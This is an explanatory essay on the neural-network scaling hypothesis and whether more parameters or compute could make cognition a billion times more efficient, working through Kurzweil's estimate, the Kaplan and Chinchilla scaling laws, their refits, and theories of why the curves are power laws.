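# The scaling hypothesis and the prospect of a billionfold gain in cognitive efficiency

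## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what "a billion times" could mean

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power produces ever more general intelligence, without new principles. Its best-known statement dates from 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network in existence. Some people who expect machine intelligence to keep growing put a number on that growth, often a billion. Whether more neurons and connections could make thinking a billion times more efficient depends on what the hypothesis asserts and on which quantity is supposed to grow a billionfold.

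### Networks, training and loss

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output goes to other neurons. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and the weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The number of connections can grow faster than the number of neurons. If every neuron in a layer of *n* connects to every neuron in the next layer of *n*, there are *n*² connections, so ten times the neurons in each layer means a hundred times the connections.

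A network starts with random parameters and makes a prediction. A formula measures how wrong the prediction was, and a learning algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The loss is the average error on data that the developers kept out of training, so memorising the training data does not lower it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

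Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word of a text without being given a dictionary or a grammar. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the finished system has a great deal of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people."

To explain why predicting words might lead to something like thought, Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, traces what a model learns as its loss falls. Loss is measured here in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to around 5, learning vocabulary and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences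 start to make sense. People given the same task reach about 0.7.

The last reductions in loss are small in bits but make a large difference to meaning. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always picks correctly, although any reader would notice the mistake. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers the loss by even less. Branwen concluded that the last fractions of a bit require most of what people call intelligence. His figures are rough, but they show that equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in ability.

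### Where the idea came from

The belief that hardware limits machine intelligence is much older than GPT-3. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers, and he expected cheap computers to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. He based his estimate of that power on the retina, as he also explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. Computer programs need roughly a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion about as well as a retina. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina and arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

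In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) made the argument from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, systems built on human knowledge did well for a time, but general methods of search and learning then overtook them by using far more computation. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation, so the lesson is about which methods succeed as computing gets cheaper. It does not address whether each calculation yields more thought than before, and it is not specific to neural networks that predict text.

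### Strong and weak versions

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton. On this view, once researchers have an architecture that scales (a network layout they can apply fairly uniformly at any size), they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Intelligence would then be "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms" at a scale that was out of reach in 2020.

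Addition illustrates the reasoning behind "the easiest way". A network can memorise sums or learn the procedure for adding. Memorising is easier at first, and a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general procedure takes up. But the internet contains far more sums than that. As the data grow, the memorised sums take up more space and still don't cover new cases, so the procedure becomes the easier solution. Branwen supposed that the same pressure applies to every subject in the data and eventually favours a general ability to learn new procedures. As evidence, he pointed to GPT-3, which could unscramble anagrams or translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word.

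Branwen had not always believed this. He called the case for pretraining "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. He agreed that perfect prediction would require understanding, but saw no guarantee that a feasible network would come close to it. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might keep absorbing surface facts forever. He changed his mind because GPT-3's gains did not taper off where he had expected. That is good evidence about models up to GPT-3's size, but weaker evidence about much larger ones.

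The weak scaling hypothesis holds that general intelligence needs the right algorithms, found one at a time, roughly as if engineers were replicating a mammalian brain module by module. Each module can scale once it exists, so a machine with the general intelligence of a rat would only need to be made larger to match a human. Branwen ascribed this view to Google's laboratory DeepMind, based on an outsider's reading of its strategy rather than the laboratory's own statement. Both versions of the hypothesis call for huge networks, but they differ over how many inventions still separate a scalable architecture from general intelligence.

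Events since 2020 have not clearly shown which version is right. Branwen asked that year whether people would soon be discussing a network a hundred times the size of GPT-3, trained on video and robotics as well as text, at the core of an agent that plans and learns from rewards across thousands of tasks. In an editorial note added in October 2025, he answered, "Roughly, yes." Such a system combines a much larger network with new parts around it, so supporters of either version can cite it as evidence.

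### Can the hypothesis fail a test?

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, also distinguish a weak and a strong version, but neither matches Branwen's. Their weak version concerns only error: test loss falls as a power law of training compute, a formula of the type *y* = *ax*ᵏ with a negative exponent *k*. Someone can accept this power law and still think that general intelligence needs five more inventions. In their strong version, new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and without warning as the loss falls. To avoid confusion with Branwen's versions, I call these the "error version" and the "ability version".

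Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the error version easy to falsify, since a loss curve that stopped falling would refute it. They also find it uninteresting by itself, because nobody would care about the curves if lower loss brought no new ability. What they call the compression hypothesis links lower loss to new ability. To predict data it has never seen, a network has to summarise the regularities in its training data, and the most compact summary is supposed to be a model of whatever process produced them. Some evidence for this comes from networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which form an internal picture of the board that affects the moves they output.

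The ability version fares worse in their analysis. It defines the new abilities as unpredictable, so it cannot list which ones will appear at which model sizes. A new skill in a larger model supports it, but a missing skill is not evidence against it, because the skill may appear in the next model. The abilities are also hard to measure. Psychologists trust tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe) in humans and other apes because the results correlate with one another and because cooperation and rivalry explain why apes would have the ability. Language models have no comparable history, and it is unclear what passing the same test measures in them.

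This succeeds against the ability version as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it, but their definition is open to challenge. It includes the claim that nobody can say which abilities will come next, which describes the present state of theory and which a supporter of scaling can drop without weakening the hypothesis. The rest can be tested once someone names an ability and a network size. Branwen made such a forecast in 2020, and it could have failed. He judged by eye from the graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, would be beaten by the time networks reached ten trillion parameters. In the same essay he asked what a model with up to a thousand times GPT-3's compute would learn, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

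The objection is partly right. The claim that intelligence will appear at some scale can't be refuted unless it comes with a budget or a date, because there is always a larger network to try. The claim that error falls as a power law is also hard to refute, though less so. Human text is partly unpredictable, so the error has to level off somewhere, and if it does so early, a supporter can blame poor data or a bad training recipe. Leveling off refutes the power law only if someone has said beforehand over what range it should hold.

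### Who believes it

In early 2025 most academics disagreed with the heads of the leading AI companies about whether scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI "are coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI.

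The most-cited survey of opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which polled its community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly affiliated with academia and about a fifth of them students. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce it. That group may be well below 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. The answers on reasoning help explain the doubt about scaling. Some 62% of that group believed that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, which almost by definition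 means rejecting Branwen's strong hypothesis.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, gave the sceptics' reasons in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that the underlying problem was that the networks are large circuits through which information flows in one direction. Such a circuit can represent some concepts only by becoming enormous, almost a lookup table, which would explain why the networks need so much data and why they have odd gaps, such as "superhuman" Go programs that ordinary players can beat. "Incremental" is a claim about capability and "expensive" is one about efficiency, and they need separate treatment because the gains could be expensive even if capability soared.

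Over the following eighteen months, AI capabilities advanced faster than cautious forecasters had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved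 one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

These results discredit the confidence some had in early 2025 that progress was about to stall. They do not show that the 76% were wrong, because the survey asked about AGI, while Todd scored benchmarks, company revenue and similar measures. Todd also names four drivers of the progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward), extra computation while a model works on its answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Only pretraining is scaling in the 2020 sense. Whether the other three count as "current approaches" or as new inventions is nearly the same question that divides Branwen's two versions.

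### Kurzweil's billion

The figure of a billion goes back to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil dated the "Singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, to 2045. He wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today."

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined is also 10²⁶, which corresponds to ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each (a hundred times Moravec's estimate for one brain). By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second,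 so a billion such purchases provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The billion is therefore a ratio between the computing capacity that the world produces in one year and the capacity of all human brains. No single mind in the calculation gets better at thinking, since a brain's worth of thought takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second at both the start and the end. Only the price of computing improves. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about fifteen years requires a doubling every six months. Kurzweil's usual figure was a doubling about every year, which takes thirty years to reach a billion. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he shortened the thirty years to twenty-five, arguing that the growth itself speeds up. The forecast for 2045 depends heavily on that acceleration.

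AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil does not explain why the upheaval should come at a billion times humanity's level rather than at humanity's own level, which the same reasoning places more than a decade earlier. It also objects that he compares one year's production of hardware with the whole existing stock of brains, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. Its more serious objection is that Kurzweil does not compare the rates of progress in hardware and software, even though he agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected brain research to supply the rest.

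Retellings changed what the billionfold figure measured. By 2011, IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* had him predicting that the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" would expand a billionfold. Kurzweil's arithmetic does not support the claim that one mind would think a billion times better or more efficiently, though either is easy to infer from that wording.

### Capability, efficiency and thirty doublings

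Cognitive efficiency means useful cognitive output per unit of compute, energy, time or money. Suppose a network grows to ten times as many neurons, its compute use grows in proportion, and it now solves twice as many problems per hour. Its capability has doubled, but its efficiency has fallen to one fifth of what it was. If compute use instead grows in proportion to the number of connections, and that number has increased a hundredfold, efficiency has fallen to one fiftieth. A better training method that gives the same results for a tenth of the compute makes training ten times as efficient, without making the network larger or more capable.

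The ratio can't measure the improvement when a large network solves a problem that the small network could never solve, however long it ran, because the small network's efficiency at that problem was zero. For this reason alone, a large network can be worth having even if it is wasteful. Anyone making a claim about efficiency therefore has to specify both the output and the resource.

A billion is about thirty doublings (2³⁰ is 1.07 billion). Thirty doublings of what is the real question, and the candidates differ a good deal:

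| What changes | What a billionfold gain would mean | Relation to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | A billion times as many calculations per second, per dollar or per joule | Cheaper calculation, with no promise of more thought from each one |
| Prediction error | Reducible loss, the part that better models can remove, falls to a billionth | Depends on what the reduction cost |
| Playing strength | Odds of a billion to one against the old version, or 3,600 points on the Elo scale used in chess | Capability only |
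| Length of task | From tasks that take a person one second to tasks that take 32 years | Capability only |
| Compute for a fixed result | A model equal to GPT-3 from 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, some minutes' work for a laptop | A direct gain in compute efficiency |
| Total work by many copies | A billion copies working at once | None, if each copy costs as much as before |

A billionfold change in one row can be a modest change in another. Total loss, for instance, has no room for a billionfold cut (thirty halvings), since it falls only by a factor of eleven between random guessing, at 8 bits per character, and human performance, at 0.7. Even where error follows a power law with no floor, it falls slowly as input grows. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.07, a billion times the input cuts the error to about a quarter. At −0.35, it cuts the error about 1,400-fold,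 and a billionfold cut would take some 10²⁶ times the input.

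## How prediction error falls as networks grow: controlled experiments

The exponents that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite come from experiments in which researchers train many networks that differ only in size, amount of data or training compute. They measure each network's loss and fit a curve through the results. If the curve is a power law, the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of the line is the exponent. The fitted formula is called a scaling law. Laboratories use it to predict the loss of a large training run from small ones, and it also gives a rough estimate of how much a billion times more parameters or compute would reduce the loss.

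It is hard to keep everything else equal when comparing networks of different sizes. Each of the main studies corrected for a factor that the previous one had left out or held at the wrong value.

### From data to size and compute

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu varied the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They shuffled a large training set, cut it into portions that started at about 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubled in size, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time.

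In all four fields the error fell as a power law, but the exponents differed so much that some fields need far more data than others for the same improvement. For image classification the exponent was 0.31, so halving the error rate takes about nine times as many images. For predicting words it was 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text, and may not be possible at all.

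A network of fixed size stopped improving once the dataset became too large for it. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Better designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent that relates error to data, so each tenfold increase in data still brought the same proportional gain. Two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same exponent, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut the loss by about 5% at every amount of data.

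Hestness and colleagues matched network size to the amount of data and did not study compute separately. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI varied size, data and compute in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Their networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, to data raised to −0.095 and to compute raised to −0.050, in each case when neither of the other two quantities limited performance. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%. For a similar number of parameters, the shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with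 48 narrower layers.

Larger networks also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, so they used data more efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large networks and stop when the loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They calculated that this takes 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller network until it almost stops improving. Adding parameters can therefore make training nearly three times as efficient in compute, but only by correcting a poor balance between network size and training time, so the gain is no longer available once the balance is right.

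"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" illustrates its advice on how to use more compute with a billionfold increase. By its exponents, the network should then grow about 3.7 million times larger, while the data should grow only about 270-fold.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas allowed the predicted loss to fall towards zero with enough compute. They knew this was impossible, because text is partly unpredictable, and they calculated where their laws would conflict. From around 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the compute law predicts a lower loss than such a slowly growing dataset could support. The loss at that point is about 1.7 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is usually several characters long, so these figures aren't comparable with the bits per character given earlier.) They estimated that the location of this crossing was uncertain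 by a factor of ten in either direction.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues had favoured network size too heavily over data. During training, the optimiser makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule fixed in advance, and they had used the same schedule for all their networks. The loss partway through such a run, while the adjustments are still large, is higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) identified the use of these partway readings as one reason for the error. Another was that many of the earlier networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends among very small networks differ slightly from those among larger ones.

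Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the network within each. The lowest loss came from networks of intermediate size, because smaller ones lacked capacity and larger ones used up the budget before they had been trained on enough text. This analysis and two others indicated that network size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportions. For a billionfold increase in compute, that means about 32,000 times as many parameters and 32,000 times as many tokens.

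DeepMind tested the result by training a network called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier network, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, against Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large, varied text collection and answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad set of exams, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also needed less compute to run. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, and it rests on only two large runs. Still, it shows that the number of connections is a poor guide to capability unless the amount of training is also known.

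Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make. A/N^α is the added loss from using a finite network, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text in a finite number of steps. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

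Compute doesn't appear in the formula because it follows from N and D. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, or about 6 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla.

### Refits and revisions

The form of the equation has held up better than its published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and repeated the fit, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print had also inflated the data penalty by about 13%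 for a typical dataset. The published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods.

Most developers have since deliberately moved away from the balance that minimises training compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter network in its *Llama 3* family on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. Such a network is small for its training budget, so it needs little compute for each answer. The published Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 1.95 for this combination, against 1.94 for Chinchilla, with a ninth of the parameters and about 22% more training compute. The refit predicts a wider gap, 2.02 against 1.97. On either fit, developers who want to limit the compute used per answer have reason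 to add data instead of parameters.

These lopsided cases are where the formula is least accurate. It adds the penalties for size and data separately, so the benefit of a larger network is the same however much text it sees. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and data and one with 134. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Their revised formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*:

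L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With *k* = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. When Videau and colleagues used the smaller runs on Meta's own grid to predict the losses of much larger ones, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other grid, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3% over the same extrapolation distance. At the compute of today's leading models, the two formulas differ about a hundredfold in the ratio of tokens to parameters they recommend. In both, the data sets a floor on the loss, because the penalty for limited text remains however large N becomes.

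### A billion times more

The simplest version of the billionfold question keeps the training text fixed and adds connections. Chinchilla's loss on the published fit is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

where the second term is the penalty for size and the third the penalty for data. A billion times the parameters shrinks the second term by a factor of about 1,150, to almost nothing. The loss falls to 1.85 and can go no lower, even with an infinite network. About a third of the reducible loss has gone, and training has cost a billion times as much, because every extra parameter has to process the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

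The same compute does far more if the developers divide it between size and data. The best division makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss then falls as compute to the power αβ/(α + β). That exponent is 0.154 on the published fit and 0.178 on the refit. Over a factor of a billion, the two fits give the following results:

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
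| Loss with a billion times the parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Loss with a billion times the compute, well divided | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| Growth in parameters in the well-divided case | 12,000-fold | 41,000-fold |
| Growth in data in the well-divided case | 86,000-fold | 24,000-fold |
| Fall in reducible loss between two well-divided budgets | 24-fold | 40-fold |

Kaplan's compute law has no irreducible term, so its exponent of 0.050 applies to the total loss. A billionfold increase in compute would therefore cut the loss by a factor of 2.8, which is a billion to the power 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues observed most of a fall this large, over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but they began with tiny networks whose loss was high. From Chinchilla's level, the same 2.8-fold fall would take the loss to 0.7, far below either estimate of the floor.

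All of these figures extrapolate far outside the data. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ operations, and a billion times Chinchilla's compute is about 200 billion times that. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve in their results as the networks grew, which they left out of the formula. The reducible loss that remains after the billionfold increase, about 0.01 on the published fit, is smaller than the uncertainty in E, which has a standard error of 0.03 in the refit. The experiments support the claim that adding parameters alone soon stops helping, but they can't show whether a billion times the compute would cut reducible loss by a factor of 24, 40 or something else.

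### What happens to efficiency

If output is defined as the inverse of reducible loss, halving that loss doubles the output. A billion times the compute then gives 24 times the output on the published fit, so output per unit of training compute falls about 40-millionfold. On the refit, it falls about 25-millionfold. If all the extra compute goes into parameters and the data stay the same, it falls about 660-millionfold.

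Thinking, as opposed to learning, happens when the trained network runs, and the compute it takes per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In the well-divided case, each token takes 12,000 times as much compute for 24 times the output, so efficiency falls about 480-fold on the published fit and about 1,000-fold on the refit. This drop is much smaller than the one in training. Getting a billion times the output this way would take more than 10⁵⁸ times the training compute, or about 10⁵⁰ times on the refit.

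Training could still become more efficient as it grows if output were measured another way, but the value of that output would have to rise more than 90-fold each time reducible loss halves (or about 50-fold on the refit). Such a rise is compatible with the scaling laws, which describe only prediction error and not the value of reducing it.

### Ord's paradox and Branwen's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that scaling is inefficient in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defined accuracy as the inverse of total loss. Under Kaplan's compute law, loss falls as the 1/20th power of compute, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan's own graph shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the resources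 it requires grow as a power of its size, but they rarely encounter powers above 3.

In Ord's account, better algorithms don't remove the difficulty. He cited an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, but the compute needed still rises just as steeply as results improve. The scaling laws are therefore evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Laboratories pursued scaling anyway because they could spend much more, and because a machine that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending.

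Ord is right that reducing error takes much more compute, but his measure, total loss, exaggerates how much. Total loss includes a part that no network can remove, so no amount of compute could halve it from Chinchilla's level. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute on the published Chinchilla fit and about 50 times on the refit, far less than a millionfold. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. By these formulas, an increase of that size roughly halves the reducible loss if it is divided well between network size and training data.

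Gwern Branwen had answered the general complaint about diminishing returns two months before Ord's essay appeared. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner compared a language model to a student who has absorbed ten good economics books and would not even double their knowledge of economics by reading a hundred more. Sumner also pointed to press reports that OpenAI's next model had fallen short of expectations. Branwen replied in the comments that the returns "have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had used the measured rate of decline to design their models. He argued that news of diminishing returns matters only if the returns are worse than the power law predicts, a point he repeats in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

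The two arguments are compatible because they address different claims. Branwen defends the scaling hypothesis, which does not specify how much computation each improvement requires. A curve that falls as predicted is evidence for the hypothesis, however shallow the curve. Ord objects to the amount of computation required, and Branwen agrees with him on that point. Branwen's reply therefore does not support the hope that more connections will make each unit of computation more productive.

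Whether the benefits grow fast enough to cover the costs is still disputed. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from 2026, a participant put OpenAI's case to Ord that the costs of training and running models rise exponentially, but so does the value they deliver. Ord accepted that gains had been steady, though dependent on exponentially growing inputs, and he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. A company can profit from an answer that took a thousand times the compute, so revenue can be evidence that a larger model is worth its price to customers, but not that it does more thinking per operation.

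### When scaling is smooth

If only a bend below the curve counts against the scaling hypothesis, the possible causes of such a bend matter. Branwen listed several possible explanations for the disappointing reports of 2024. A training run might have become unstable, the model might have received too little extra compute to improve visibly, or it might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on practical tasks. Only some of these would be bad news for scaling. A smooth curve depends on conditions that must hold before size helps at all, and these conditions get harder to meet as networks grow.

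One condition is a training task that a network can't do well on by taking a shortcut. Predicting the next token meets this condition unusually well, because every token provides a correction and the loss keeps falling only if the predictions improve. By contrast, a network that sorts pictures into a few categories can score well after learning a small number of telltale features, which leaves little for a larger network to learn.

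The data must also contain structure at many levels of difficulty, from spelling to long arguments. The rarer patterns must recur often enough, and in enough different forms, for a network to learn them. If the data are too simple or mostly noise, the network soon learns all it can from them. Even with good data, a network may not learn what its developers want. A network trained on random web pages will learn forum slang and celebrity gossip well before it learns advanced mathematics, so its loss can fall exactly as predicted while its mathematics hardly improves.

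Signals have to pass through all the layers of the network without becoming far too strong or too weak. If each of 100 layers strengthens a signal by 10%, it ends up nearly 14,000 times stronger, and if each weakens it by 10%, less than a thirty-thousandth remains. Designers keep signals in range by adding paths that carry them around each layer and by rescaling them. The simplest optimisers, which worked for small networks, also perform poorly on large transformers.

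Poor training settings can easily be mistaken for a limit on scaling. When the larger language networks of Hestness and colleagues began to show higher error than the trend predicted, adjusting the size of the optimiser's steps and the number of examples per step usually closed most of the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were clearly worse when the step-size schedule was planned for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. Other faults show up only in larger networks. If a programming error leaks a trace of the next token into the input, a small network may be unable to use it, while a larger one learns to copy the answer and becomes useless at prediction.

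The line on a published graph is straight partly because people had already solved the engineering problems that arose at the network sizes plotted. Extending it by another nine orders of magnitude assumes that they will also solve the problems that arise at larger sizes.

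## Why the curves have this shape, and where theory says they flatten

A curve fitted to past losses doesn't explain why the loss falls at that rate or show where it will stop falling, because both depend on what produces the power law. A better network design might make the curve steeper if the exponent comes from the design, but it could only lower the curve if the exponent comes from the structure of the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists several rival explanations based on the data and on how networks represent it, and adds that the architecture and the optimiser may matter too.

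### Fitting a surface

To record the temperature across a region, one can divide a map into squares and store one value for each. Halving the width of the squares takes four times as many values. If height matters too, the squares become cubes and halving their width takes eight times as many. In *d* dimensions, halving the width takes 2^d times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. An image or a text may consist of thousands of numbers, but they supposed that a trained network reduces it to a much smaller number *d* of quantities that matter for the task. This number is the intrinsic dimension. The network then uses its N parameters to divide the *d*-dimensional space into about N regions, each with a width *s* proportional to N^(−1/d). Many networks compute functions made of flat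 pieces, and a flat piece laid over a smooth curve misses it by an amount proportional to *s*². The loss grows as the square of the miss:

loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent is therefore 4/*d*. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with random parameters, and varied the dimension by giving the teacher between 2 and 19 inputs. The dimension they measured inside the trained networks was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent.

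The formula works much less well for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-type networks. They had proposed 4/*d* only as a minimum, since real data may be simpler than a generic surface, so the result doesn't refute their theory, but it does mean the theory can't predict the exponent for language. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 is the fairer comparison because it excludes the irreducible loss, and it implies a dimension of only about 12, which widens the gap.

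The effect of a billionfold increase in parameters depends heavily on the dimension. With 53 dimensions, each region becomes only about a third narrower, while with 12 it becomes between five and six times narrower.

### Common patterns and rare skills

Another explanation is based on how much of the variation in the data each pattern accounts for. In simple linear networks, the patterns that account for the most variation also cause the largest corrections during training, so the network learns them first. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) showed that if the strength of the *i*-th pattern is proportional to i^−(1+a), the loss of a linear model falls as N^−a. The paper also showed that *a* is proportional to 1/*d* for smooth functions on a *d*-dimensional surface, so fitting a surface and learning the strongest patterns are two descriptions of the same process.

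Experiments with image classifiers support the idea that the data determine the exponent. Merging the categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while using different images or adding noise affected it strongly. The mathematics is less reliable for language models, because it assumes a fixed set of patterns and language models develop their own during training.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge comes in separate skills, which they called quanta, and that a network learns the most often needed ones first. A network may acquire each skill abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills. They confirmed the predicted power law on artificial datasets built to have this structure.

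The calculation takes three steps. Suppose that text calls for the *k*-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and that a missing skill always costs the same amount of loss. A network with room for the first *n* skills then loses only on the rest, so its remaining loss is proportional to

(n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + … ≈ n^−a / a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^−a. With *a* = 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, multiplying the parameters by a billion reduces this part of the loss about 1,150-fold.

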